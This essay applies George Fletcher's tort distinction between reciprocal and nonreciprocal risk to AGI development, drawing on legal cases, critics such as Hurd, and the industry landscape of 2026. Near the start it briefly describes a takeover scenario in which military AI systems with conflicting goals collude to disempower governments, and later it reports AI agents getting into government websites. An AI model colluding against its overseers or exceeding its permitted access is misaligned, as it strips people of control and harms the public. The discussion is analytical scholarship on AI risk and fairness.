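# Reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk: a fairness test for AGI development

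## What it means to impose a risk, and who is building AGI

A reciprocal risk is a danger that people impose on one another in roughly the same degree and kind, as two careful drivers on the same road do. A nonreciprocal risk is greater in degree than any the exposed party imposes in return, and different in kind. For example, a landowner who builds a reservoir above a neighbour's coal mine endangers the mine, while the miner does nothing that threatens the landowner to a similar extent. The American legal scholar Fletcher (1972) built a theory of accident law on this distinction in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*. Under his theory, people must bear reciprocal risks without compensation, but anyone injured by a nonreciprocal risk has a right to it.

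Is the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) like the danger drivers pose to one another, or like the danger from the reservoir? AGI means an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The worst harm people fear from it is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how such a loss could begin without extinction. In this scenario, every country's military comes to depend on AI for its defence, the AI systems running the American and Chinese forces both turn out to have goals that conflict with their operators' goals, and the two systems cooperate to disempower both governments.

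Both comparisons have some merit. The people who build AGI would die with everyone else in an extinction, which makes them look a little like drivers. But they also choose whether and how to build it, and most of the people it endangers don't build AGI.

### Risk and risk imposition

In ordinary speech, a risk is something bad that might happen. Risk analysts usually mean the probability of the bad event multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) traces this usage to a 1975 reactor safety study. By this measure, a one in a thousand chance of an accident that kills fifty people is a risk of 0.05 expected deaths.

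The probability of a car crash comes from counting past crashes, but there are no past AGIs to count. Placani and Broadhead explain in *Risk, Responsibility, and Their Relations* that a frequency needs a large class of repeated cases, which a unique event doesn't have. A probability of catastrophe from AGI is therefore a degree of belief that evidence can support well or poorly, and two informed people can disagree about it without either having miscounted. This is a reason to distrust any verdict on AGI that depends on an exact figure, but not to dismiss the danger. An engineer judging a new type of component also has no failure record to consult, and the component may still fail.

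Multiplying probability by severity also discards information needed to judge fairness. Compare exposing one person to a 0.9 chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 0.01 chance. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.9 rather than 1), but it spares a hundred people a small risk by making one person very likely to die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry proposes looking beyond probability and severity to the acts of taking and imposing risks, because these have other morally relevant features, such as who contributes to the danger, with what intentions, and who benefits.

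*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk broadly, as making it more likely that something bad will happen to someone else. One of its cases is from Chandler, Arizona, where Google was testing self-driving taxis in 2018. A car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family protested: "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." None of the protesters was physically harmed, but in Tempe an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a woman. Under the broad definition, the operators imposed a risk in both places. Philosophers call a risk that never results in harm a "pure" risk.

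Someone can impose a risk without causing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes two motorists who drive equally recklessly, only one of whom injures somebody. Both have breached a duty to the people they endangered, but only the one who caused the injury has to pay damages. Similarly, a company developing AGI can be imposing a risk of catastrophe before any catastrophe occurs, and if none ever does, that will not show there was no risk.

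Taking a risk differs from imposing one because the person who chooses the danger also bears it, as a smoker alone on a balcony does. In a middle case, someone accepts a risk that another person creates, as a patient does before surgery. The family in Chandler had neither chosen the danger nor accepted it.

Exposure is the easiest of these ideas to confuse with imposition. Suppose a pilot's own house stands under the flight path. The pilot shares the neighbours' danger from falling debris, and probably has a stronger motive to maintain the aircraft, but the neighbours still do nothing to endanger the pilot. Similarly, AI developers would die in an extinction along with everyone else. This shared exposure bears on their incentives, but reciprocity requires that the other people in danger impose a comparable risk on the developers.

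### The legal terms

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets a person who has been wronged sue the wrongdoer. The court usually orders the wrongdoer to pay money (damages) and occasionally orders them to stop (an injunction). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes tort law as dealing with two basic matters: how people may treat each other, and whose problem it is when things go wrong.

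Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so good faith is not enough. In the leading English case, neighbours warned a farmer that his hayrick might catch fire. He did his honest best but made matters worse, and he had to pay when the fire destroyed the cottages next door. Under strict liability, even excellent care is no defence. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the difference by comparing motorists with people who use explosives. A motorist has a duty not to injure others by driving badly, whereas a blaster has a duty not to injure others by blasting and breaches it whenever a blast hurts someone, however careful the preparations.

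Whether an AI company would be legally liable under either rule will vary by country. The comparison with AGI relies on the reasoning about fairness behind the rules. A reader can accept that reasoning without believing that any existing court would apply it.

An *ex ante* view judges a risk by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while an *ex post* view judges it by what happens to them. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes ten million people who live under flight paths and get nothing from air travel. Each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of a severe injury, such as losing an arm, from falling aircraft parts. Ex ante, each person has only a weak complaint. But the expected number of injuries is ten, so it is practically certain that somebody will be severely injured. Ex post, that person's complaint counts at full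 weight, even though nobody can yet say who it will be.

Extinction is different because it would kill everyone or no one. If its probability were one in a hundred, a figure used here only for the arithmetic, each living person's chance of dying in the catastrophe would also be one in a hundred. That is ten thousand times the risk to people under the flight path, yet by far the most likely outcome would be no victims. The usual defence of aviation, that each person's risk is tiny, would therefore not apply to a risk of that size, and neither would the usual complaint, that somebody is bound to get hurt. Smaller harms from AI, which affect some people and not others, fit Endörfer's case much better.

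### Who is building AGI in late 2026

Very few companies are in a position to build AGI. In June 2026 Cotra put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within a few months of one another in capability. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, also develop leading models. Nvidia supplies chips to the industry, and Chinese companies compete with the American ones.

The closeness of the race complicates the idea of imposing a risk. If one company stopped, another might reach the same point a few months later, so each can argue that it adds little to the danger. This is some reason not to blame a single firm for all of the danger, but it is a much weaker defense of the firms as a group. Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account to cover risks that arise from the separate actions of many agents.

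Most adults in a rich country can become drivers, but almost no one can afford to become a frontier AI developer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, roughly ninety times the $433 million it spent in 2023. Buying shares in a developer does not bring control either. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's plan for its stock-market listing gave seven co-founders 50.1% of ordinary shareholder voting power, through a single share that a company holds for them.

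Governments take part as well. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and have a committee of each board read the results. The accord is voluntary and leaves room for later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise. He also backs the rapid construction of data centres over local objections, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). At the White House event, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario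 Amodei, said that the technology "has very real risks".

Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the accord gives no public authority the power to receive the auditors' reports or punish a company, and that the governments of the Global South could only watch. The second objection bears more directly on fairness. An existential catastrophe would also harm voters in Ghana or Peru, who lack the say that American voters have, at least indirectly, through a government that signed.

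More than a billion people use AI, out of a world population of over eight billion. Unlike the people in Endörfer's example, users get something in return for the danger, and their money helps pay for development. But they can hardly be called participants in the decision, because cancelling a subscription only slightly lowers the company's revenue and barely changes the user's own exposure. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

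It is hard to dispute that AGI developers impose risks on people without their consent, but the lack of consent alone doesn't settle whether this is permissible. Drivers don't ask their town for permission either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, if every resident could veto every risk, residents would block one another and nobody could drive. Some risks must therefore be permissible without the agreement of everyone they affect, and reciprocity is one proposed way to decide which.

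### What a fairness test could decide

A fairness test could bear on three separate questions: whether the people endangered by AGI have a right to compensation, who must bear a loss, and whether development may continue. Even if the danger is nonreciprocal, it doesn't immediately follow that the developers must pay or that they must stop.

Fletcher bases the right to compensation on the risk alone. A householder injured by a falling aircraft part is entitled to compensation, because householders pose no danger to aircraft, but a driver who suffers the greater harm in an ordinary collision is not, if nobody was at fault.

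Who must bear the loss also depends on whether the injurer has an excuse. In a short retrospect on the article, Fletcher (1986) listed two principles, that liability requires a nonreciprocal risk and that an excuse defeats liability. For example, courts have sometimes excused dog owners who had no reason to know that their dog was vicious. In Fletcher's view, a neighbour bitten by such a dog still has a right to recover, because she faced more than her fair share of danger, but it would be unfair to make the owner pay. Fletcher suggests that victims like her might have priority in a public insurance scheme. New Zealand already compensates injured people from a common fund, so neither the victim nor the injurer has to bear the loss.

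Fletcher says that a breach of someone's right to equal security does not entitle them to have the activity stopped, because society may have good reason to distribute risk unequally as long as the injured are compensated. In his account of American law, for example, airlines are strictly liable for damage on the ground, but they still fly. Courts do sometimes forbid conduct in advance, typically when harm is virtually certain. Anyone who wants to halt AGI development on grounds of fairness therefore needs a premise besides nonreciprocity.

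The case for that premise looks stronger for existential catastrophe than for the hazards Fletcher had in mind. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the US securities regulator, an incident Görgen recounts. Money can repair most of the damage from such an intrusion. Fletcher treats compensation as a surrogate for the equal security that the victim has lost, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Either people have to be compensated beforehand, for the exposure itself, or the complaint has to be against the activity.

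## Fletcher's distinction between reciprocal and nonreciprocal risk

American courts have long made some people pay for accidents they took every care to prevent. Fletcher begins with a list of these strict liability cases: crashing aircraft, escaped wild animals, blasting, fumigating and crop dusting. The activities were lawful and their risks reasonable. In his view, the law had never recognised a principle explaining why these activities carried strict liability and others did not.

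Fletcher answers that the activities on the list impose nonreciprocal risks. To apply this test, a judge compares what the two parties were doing. The judge does not consider how useful the injurer's activity is to society, or whether awarding damages would make other people more careful. The judge then decides separately whether the injurer has an excuse. Fletcher calls the whole scheme the paradigm of reciprocity.

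### The reservoir and the dock

The reservoir above the coal mine comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. The Fletcher in the case name owned the mine. The contractors who built the reservoir found old coal shafts beneath it and ignored them, according to a case summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The reservoir broke the first time it was filled, and the water ran through the shafts into the mine. The contractors had been negligent, but they were independent, so the landowner was not liable for their negligence. The mine owner could win only if the landowner was liable even though he was not at fault.

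The plaintiff won, and Fletcher thinks the judges reached the right result for poor reasons. Justice Blackburn, in the court below, held landowners responsible for anything they bring onto their land that will naturally do mischief if it escapes. But water in a pipe and fire in a fireplace also fit that description. Lord Cairns came closer to a good reason when he called the reservoir a "non-natural" use of the land. In mining country, a reservoir was a danger that the neighbours were not used to and would not have accepted as part of their way of life.

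Fletcher then imagines the same reservoir in textile country, among other people's mills, dams and reservoirs. It is as dangerous as before, but the neighbour it floods also keeps water that could have flooded its owner. Fletcher would deny recovery here because strict liability would not benefit the mill owners as a group. Each would exchange the risk of being flooded for the risk of paying for flooding someone else. Some would still be unluckier than others, and one could argue for spreading their losses, but he regards that as closer to taxation than to tort law. The same reservoir, with the same chance of bursting, can therefore impose a reciprocal or a nonreciprocal risk, depending on whether its neighbours impose a similar risk on its owner.

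His other leading case is *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began, with winds of fifty miles an hour. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing each line as it broke, and the waves threw it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) agreed that leaving would have been highly imprudent and that the crew had shown good seamanship, but it still made the shipowner pay. The majority compared the owner to a starving man, who may take food without guilt but must pay for it once he can afford to. Two judges dissented because they thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that people who build docks and contract to moor ships there accept the risk of storms.

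The important fact for Fletcher is that the ship endangered the dock, which posed no similar danger to the ship. If two sailors had tied their boats to the same buoy in rough weather, each boat could have scraped the other, and in his view neither sailor should recover damages.

*Vincent* supports Fletcher less well than *Rylands* does. The majority relied on the crew's deliberate use of someone else's property to save the ship. They said that the owner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown her against the dock, though the dock would have posed just as little risk to the ship in that case. Fletcher could presumably reach the same result by calling the accident excused. He also concedes in a footnote that the case is "not entirely apt" for his theory, because shipowners and dock owners can bargain with each other over who bears such losses.

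### Aircraft, animals and drivers

In Fletcher's example of the falling aircraft part, the householder can recover damages without proving fault. Two aircraft in the same airspace endanger each other, so after a mid-air collision a pilot should pay only if someone flew or maintained a plane negligently. The American Law Institute publishes the Restatements, summaries of American common law that courts often follow. Shortly before Fletcher wrote, it had also adopted strict liability for ground damage from aircraft. It had first proposed this only for abnormal aviation risks, then extended it to all aviation risks a session later.

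Courts have since moved away from that position. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, reports that they now tend to require proof of negligence for ground damage too. This change counts against Fletcher's claim that reciprocity explains what courts do, though it can't show that he was wrong about what is fair.

The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, but the owner of an ordinary pet is not. Fletcher argues that most people have pets, children or friends who create some danger for the neighbours, and that these dangers roughly cancel out. Someone who brings an unruly horse into the city creates more danger than this shared level. The explanation is plausible, but the law does not always follow it. In *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, the legal scholar Kenneth Simons (2009) notes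 that half of American jurisdictions have statutes that make owners strictly liable for dog bites even when the dog had always been gentle.

The theory also covers negligence. Careful drivers owe one another nothing after a collision, but a negligent driver is liable because he imposes more risk on other drivers than they impose on him. Fletcher concludes that negligence and strict liability, which lawyers usually treat as opposites, rest on the same principle and differ only in the background against which a court measures the risk. The traditional rule that a careless victim recovers nothing also fits, at least where the victim's carelessness endangered the defendant, because the two risks are then equal. The theory covers deliberate attacks too. In one of Fletcher's cases, a landlord lunged at a woman and her husband with pliers, suddenly putting them in danger when they had posed no comparable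 risk to him.

Fletcher calls these backgrounds communities of risk, and they are nested. Keeping a dog is a reciprocal risk among all the residents of a town, and normal driving is one among people who drive normally. He suggests that even negligent driving might be reciprocal among negligent drivers. A member of any such community who injures another member without exceeding the shared level of danger does not have to pay damages.

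The same act can impose reciprocal risk on some people and nonreciprocal risk on others. Two careful drivers impose similar risks on each other, but Fletcher lists motoring among the activities that impose nonreciprocal risks on people nearby, including pedestrians. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which community of risk a court chooses, and he gives no rule for choosing. He mentions a motorist who runs down a pedestrian walking to his own parked car, a victim who could be classed as a pedestrian or as a fellow driver. Fletcher says only that such problems need further thought. He also admits that the boundaries between communities are often extremely difficult to draw in a complex society, where people belong to many overlapping groups.

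### The right to equal security

These cases rest on a principle of equality. In a 1958 essay, the philosopher John Rawls held that everyone involved in or affected by a practice is entitled to equal liberty, and to as much of it as everyone can have at once. Fletcher replaces liberty with security, so that each person has a right to "the maximum amount of security compatible with a like security for everyone else". He offers this as an analogy and does not try to derive it from Rawls's wider theory.

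In practice, whether Fletcher counts risks as reciprocal depends almost entirely on whether people impose them on one another equally. Motorists expose one another to grave risks and ballplayers expose one another to slight ones, and Fletcher treats both as reciprocal. Members of a very dangerous community could therefore have no claim against one another, as long as they all contributed about equally to the danger.

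Fletcher argues that people who contribute to a danger can't complain about it because they have waived some of their own security. Drivers give up a degree of safety to pursue a riskier activity, so they can't object when other drivers impose the same risk on them. How much security victims can claim depends on their own conduct. A householder under a flight path has waived nothing by living there, and neither has the miner below the reservoir. The benefit to society can't cancel their claims, because nobody can waive someone else's right by pointing out how useful that would be.

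### Compulsion and unavoidable ignorance

The difference between an excuse and a justification helps explain the second stage of the theory. Someone who justifies a risk argues that it was worth running, and that anyone in the same position may run it again. Self-defence is the familiar example. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong or the risk excessive, but denies that he could fairly have been expected to avoid it. For Fletcher, the victim has no claim if the risk was justified, but still has one if it was excused, as in the case of the vicious dog.

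Fletcher finds the two basic excuses in *Weaver v. Ward*, an English case of 1616. The judges imagined a man whose hand someone else seizes and uses to strike a third person, and a man firing a musket when the victim suddenly runs across his line of fire. The first excuse is compulsion and the second is unavoidable ignorance, the same two that Aristotle had named.

Fletcher's modern example of compulsion is a New York case from 1941. According to Casebriefs' *Cordas v. Peerless Transp. Co*, an armed robber fleeing from his victim got into a taxi and demanded to be driven away. The driver jumped out with the engine running, and the empty cab mounted the pavement and injured a pedestrian. Fletcher doesn't think the driver did the right thing, because there was a crowd nearby and jumping out increased the total danger to human life. But the law can't very well require a man to stay in a car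 with a gun pointed at him. The excuse is not available to people who created the emergency themselves, which matters for anyone who pleads the pressure of circumstances.

Fletcher illustrates ignorance with an accident on Lake Erie in December 1929, which the appeals judge Simons (1933) describes in *Smith v. Lampe*. Lampe owned a tug and a barge that were out in thick fog. He had arranged with the tug's captain to go to the breakwater and "blow them in" if the fog lasted. Smith, who lived near the shore and knew nothing of this, heard engines coming too close to land and sounded his car horn to warn the boats off. The captain mistook the horn for the signal from the harbour and steered towards it. The tug got away, but the barge struck rock and sank with its cargo.

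The honking was dangerous, and Fletcher remarks that one would have wanted an injunction against it if injunctions could be instantaneous. Yet nobody could expect Smith to find out every possible meaning of a horn in the fog. He escaped liability on appeal because the court held that his honking was not the legal cause of the loss, since he could not have foreseen any injury from it. The court did not call this an excuse, but Fletcher believes that judges often deal with excusable ignorance under the heading of legal cause. He gives the example of a Utah company that did not have to pay after its blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. Fletcher's interpretation makes sense of the results, but the judges in these cases thought they were deciding about causation.

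People who blast, fumigate or dust crops for a living rarely have either excuse, because they generally act voluntarily and know the characteristic dangers of their work. Their liability therefore usually depends only on the theory's first stage.

### The paradigm of reasonableness

Fletcher calls the rival approach the paradigm of reasonableness. Under it, a court asks only whether the risk's benefits to society exceed its costs. If they do, the victim bears the loss, and if they don't, the injurer pays.

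Fletcher dates the change to the middle of the nineteenth century. In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man trying to separate two fighting dogs raised his stick and hit a bystander in the eye. The Massachusetts court ruled that the bystander had to prove a lack of ordinary care. Later judges applied this test to risks that people took knowingly. A streetcar company might know that its cars occasionally jumped the tracks, but preventing this would have raised fares substantially, so it was better on balance to let the accidents happen. Fletcher wonders why streetcar passengers should prosper at the expense of the people the cars hit. Writing in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1986, he considered this history the article's real contribution, although most people cited it for the theory of liability.

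The best-known statement of the cost-benefit test is by the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. A barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, was holed by a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help from two tugs whose pumps would have kept her afloat. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury if it happens (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take a precaution when

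B < PL

that is, when the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Hand put no figures to the letters. He decided that it was fair to require an attendant during working hours, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The two paradigms can give different results, as some invented figures for the reservoir show. Suppose that a lining would cost $100,000 a year and prevent any flood, and that without it there is a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $5 million of damage to the mine. PL is then 0.01 × $5,000,000, or $50,000 a year. The lining costs twice that, so leaving it out is not negligent, and under the paradigm of reasonableness the miner gets nothing if the mine floods. Under the paradigm of reciprocity the miner gets $5 million, because the mine never exposed the reservoir's owner to a comparable risk.

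An owner who cared only about money would leave the reservoir unlined under either rule, because paying $5 million once in a hundred years averages $50,000 a year, which is less than the lining costs. The choice of paradigm would determine who pays for the flood.

The paradigms can also conflict in the opposite direction. If the lining cost only $20,000 a year, and the reservoir were in a valley where every mill owner had an unlined one, each owner would be negligent by Hand's formula. But they would all have endangered one another equally, so on Fletcher's principle none of them should have to pay the others.

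Fletcher also doubts that the formula is as exact as it looks, because adding up the costs and benefits of a risk means first leaving out all the consequences that nobody can foresee. His own test instead requires judging whether two risks are alike and whether one is excessive, and he accepts that lawyers find this unscientific. Economically minded critics such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner questioned whether the test was coherent. Even an admirer like Hurd called her essay, *Nonreciprocal Risk Imposition, Unjust Enrichment, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, a "critical celebration".

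### Paying for a risk and stopping it

In Fletcher's account, victims of a nonreciprocal risk are entitled to damages but not to a ban on the activity, because he sees the role of tort law as "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities".

This argument depends largely on the activity being "socially useful." Fletcher objects to bans because a community should not have to give up activities that serve its interests as a whole. So he excludes social benefit when deciding about damages, but considers it when deciding whether the activity may continue. He cites *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co.* (1970), in which New York's highest court treated a cement company's liability for air pollution as a matter of the parties' rights, but considered the economic impact of closing the plant when it decided whether to order an injunction. His argument therefore doesn't protect an activity whose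 expected harms exceed its benefits. He doesn't say that such an activity must stop, but someone who wanted to stop it could accept everything he says about compensation.

If paying damages would put the injurer out of business, requiring compensation would amount to a ban. Fletcher thinks the just way to avoid this is to subsidise the injurer or compensate the victims from public funds, rather than cut the victims' claims. The public would then be paying to keep an activity it wants.

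### The common-usage rule

American law makes a distinction close to Fletcher's in its rule on abnormally dangerous activities. The first Restatement, in 1938, reserved strict liability for dangerous activities that were also uncommon. Section 520 of the Second Restatement turned this into factors for courts to weigh, including the degree of risk, the gravity of the likely harm, whether reasonable care could remove the danger, whether the activity suited its location, and its value to the community. The extent to which the activity was "a matter of common usage" counted against strict liability.

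Section 20 of the Third Restatement requires only that an activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be "one of common usage". Blasting meets both requirements, but driving fails the second because a large fraction of the community drives.

Fletcher argued in 1972 that uncommon activities attract strict liability because an activity with few participants is likely to be nonreciprocal. The Third Restatement gives the same reason. In a comment that Simons quotes, it describes the risks of a widespread activity as "imposed by the many on each other". It also drops the activity's value to the community as a factor, so an activity can no longer escape strict liability by being useful, which brings the rule closer to Fletcher's view. Under a separate provision, liability depends on whether the injured person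 sought a benefit from the danger. If an animal escapes from a zoo and injures someone living nearby, the zoo is strictly liable, but a visitor who came to see the animals has to prove negligence.

Common usage is still only a rough stand-in for reciprocity. Shavell points out that under the Third Restatement, an activity can count as common even if only one company carries it on, as long as it is pervasive in the community. A gas company with pipes under every street could qualify, though its customers pose no similar danger to the company. AI would raise the same ambiguity, since a few companies build it and more than a billion people use it. Courts have also classed operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and spraying pesticides as common, though other courts have disagreed about pesticides. In such cases the rule can deny strict liability to the people Fletcher would compensate.

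Shavell would abolish the requirement. He argues that a dangerous activity does more harm when more people engage in it, so it makes little sense to relax the law because the activity is common. He has found no other country that limits strict liability in this way, and believes that the advisers to the 1938 Restatement made the requirement up. He judges rules by how well they reduce accidents, and rejects Fletcher's view that only one-sided risks call for strict liability. Yet on driving he reaches nearly the same result as Fletcher. He argues for holding drivers strictly liable when they hit pedestrians and cyclists, but does not propose it for collisions between drivers.

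## How to compare two risks, and whether one-sidedness matters morally

Fletcher's test works only if a judge can tell whether two people endanger each other in roughly the same degree and kind. Sometimes this is obvious. A householder asleep in bed, for example, is no danger to an aircraft. It is harder when both people create some danger. Near the end of his article, Fletcher wrote that if one man owns a dog and his neighbour owns a cat, the risks presumably offset each other, but he asked what to say if one man drives a car and the other rides a bicycle. He called such questions a matter of judgement and left them open.

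### A lorry and a bicycle

Suppose a lorry driver and a cyclist use the same road every weekday, both of them carefully. Each has the same chance of colliding with the other, so the risk looks reciprocal if we compare only the probability of a collision. But the cyclist would probably be badly hurt and the lorry driver would probably be fine, so the risk looks one-sided if we compare their chances of dying.

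Multiplying probability by severity takes account of both, but it requires a common unit. Suppose that in a year the lorry has a one in 100,000 chance of killing the cyclist, and the cyclist has an even chance of scraping the lorry's paint, at a cost of $200. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected losses are

cyclist: 1/100,000 × $10,000,000 = $100

lorry owner: 1/2 × $200 = $100

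The two risks come out equal, though hardly anyone would say that the two people endanger each other equally.

A judge could refuse to weigh scraped paint against deaths. Geistfeld (2003), in *Economic Analysis in a Unified Conception of Tort Law*, points out that tort law has traditionally ranked people's interests and has consistently put physical security above other people's liberty to act. He also quotes a leading treatise that places human safety above mere property rights. Under that ranking, the scraped paint hardly counts, so the risk is one-sided. The ranking doesn't help compare two risks of bodily injury, such as a small chance of death on one side and a larger chance of a broken wrist on the other.

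The judge also has to choose how to describe what the two people are doing. Describing both as using the road makes their risks look alike, but leaves out that one is driving a heavy goods vehicle and the other is pedalling. Fletcher admitted that someone could similarly argue that all sports that send objects through the air create the same kind of risk, whether the objects are baseballs, arrows or bullets.

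Fletcher gives two reasons for his principle, and only the second makes the kind of danger matter as well as the amount. The first is that everyone has a right to equal security. Suppose the cyclist keeps a fierce dog next door to the lorry driver, and the dog endangers the driver about as much as the lorry endangers the cyclist. By the first reason the two are even, because each is as safe as the other. The second reason is that people waive some of their security by taking part in a dangerous activity. Someone who keeps a dog has not obviously waived any security against lorries, so by this reason the two may not be even.

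The comparison also depends on the period over which the risks are counted. Suppose the neighbours swap roles on Sundays, when the lorry driver cycles and the cyclist drives an equally dangerous van. On any one day, the risk runs entirely one way. Over a year, 250 weekdays against 50 Sundays gives a ratio of five to one, and if the neighbours exchange jobs halfway through their careers, the ratio over their working lives is one to one. Fletcher never says whether five to one is "roughly the same degree". And if the accident happens on a Tuesday in the first year, the judge must decide whether to count risks that nobody has imposed yet.

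A shorter period can change the result too. The lorry is extremely dangerous for the few seconds when it turns across the cyclist's path, but much less dangerous on average over the day's deliveries. Fletcher noticed this effect in the case of the man who hit a bystander while separating two dogs. The risk levels out if we look at the whole activity of separating the dogs instead of the moment when the man raised the stick. Fletcher was discussing excuses, but a judge comparing two risks faces the same choice of period.

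The comparison also depends on how we define the community of risk. If nearly everyone in the town drives, is driving a reciprocal risk for the few who only cycle? Fletcher asked a similar question about crop dusting, whether everyone must do it for the risk to be reciprocal or half the community is enough. He was tempted to say that a risk is always nonreciprocal for someone who doesn't take part in the activity. This would protect the cyclist only if the judge decided that cycling in traffic doesn't count as taking part in the activity.

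### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

Hurd argues that nobody can make these comparisons coherently, and that they would have little moral point anyway. She starts by asking what the injurer unfairly gains. In the ship and dock case, the shipowner saved a valuable ship by the same act that damaged the dock. But a reservoir owner gains nothing from a flood and loses the reservoir. If there is an unfair gain, it must come earlier, from enjoying an activity that endangers the neighbours more than they endanger the owner.

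Hurd's example is a man who keeps an ocelot, a medium-sized wildcat. His unfair advantage begins on the day he brings it home and ends when he leaves the gate open and it mauls a child. On this reasoning, a second owner with an equally dangerous ocelot has taken the same advantage of the neighbours, even if the animal never gets out. Hurd concludes that, by the logic of Fletcher's theory, people "should be taxed for risks, not sued for harms", which is the opposite of what tort law does.

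Fletcher might reply that courts wait for an injury because risks are hard to detect before then. Hurd finds this answer clumsy, because the criminal law punishes reckless drivers who hit nobody.

She also finds it puzzling that Fletcher allows excuses. If I take your umbrella because I think it is mine, I still have to give it back. Likewise, someone who gained unfairly from a one-sided risk should hand over the gain, even if he could not have known about the danger.

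The argument about excuses depends on treating the injurer's gain as the basis of the complaint, which doesn't fit all of Fletcher's cases. The man who honked his horn in the fog on Lake Erie gained nothing by it. Fletcher usually describes the complaint as a loss of security, which doesn't by itself settle who should pay, so the excuses can be defended. Her argument about harm is harder to answer, because people lose security when the ocelot arrives, whether or not it bites anyone.

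The legal philosopher Jules Coleman once accepted a similar consequence. Under his "annulment" theory, which Hurd discusses in a footnote, justice requires cancelling wrongful gains, and a gain can be wrongful even if nobody is harmed. As Hurd reads the theory, it required damages for some people who had only been put at risk. Coleman later abandoned it.

Fletcher's theory therefore has a serious gap as a description of tort law. The gap may not count against his idea of fairness, though, because any compensation for a danger like extinction would have to be paid beforehand.

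### Whether the comparison is coherent

Hurd next imagines a society that took the principle seriously. Everyone who imposed more risk than average would pay into a fund, and everyone exposed to more than their share would draw from it. Pit bull owners would pay because they imposed more risk than poodle owners, and snowmobile drivers because they imposed more than cross-country skiers. An assessor would have to add up all the risks each household imposed on the other, not just those from pets, since the pit bull owner's neighbour might own a tractor that could roll, a pond that could flood and a store of poison. Hurd treats this only as a practical difficulty, which need not defeat the principle.

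Hurd's deeper objection is that risks don't exist in the world, so no one can add them up. If physical events are determined, a bullet that misses someone's head by an inch was never going to hit it, and the true probability of a hit was zero. When people call the shot risky, they are describing what they did not know. A judge therefore has to choose whose knowledge to use. Using either the injurer's or the victim's would be unfair to the other. An omniscient observer would already know what will happen, and so would see no risks. A judge could invent a neutral observer, but Hurd sees no reason to blame the injurer for a danger that only this observer could have recognised.

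If this objection succeeded, it would equally rule out Learned Hand's formula, which also needs a probability, and ordinary negligence law, where courts regularly ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen. A comparison of risks can use the evidence that was reasonably available at the time. Some cases will remain unclear because the evidence was poor, but that is a reason for caution only in those cases.

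Her argument is stronger when she asks how a judge should sort risks into types, because any two risks are alike under some description and different under another. Suppose one neighbour keeps an ocelot and another hangs heavy safes over the pavement. Ocelots tend to pounce from high places, so both neighbours create "risks from above", as do golfers and people who keep pigeons. If the judge used whatever categories the available statistics happen to cover, the verdict would depend on which data people had happened to collect.

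The objection is serious if risks must match in kind, but less so if they are compared by degree, because a judge can ask how likely the ocelot and the safe are to kill somebody without deciding whether they belong to the same category. The judge still needs some classification to estimate the probabilities. The cyclist's chance of dying under a lorry, for example, depends on whether the figures cover all lorries, lorries at night, or lorries driven by this driver. Insurers face the same problem and still set premiums. The judge can reasonably expect a range of estimates for each side, which is enough to identify large differences but not small ones.

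### Risks that never cause harm

Hurd doubts that unequal risk wrongs anybody, even if someone could solve the measurement problem. She argues that if you walk under one of the suspended safes without ever learning it was there, and it doesn't fall, your life has gone no worse than that of someone who took another street, so there is nothing to compensate. The person who hung the safe may be culpable, and the criminal law may punish him for it, but in her terminology he has wronged only the people he harms.

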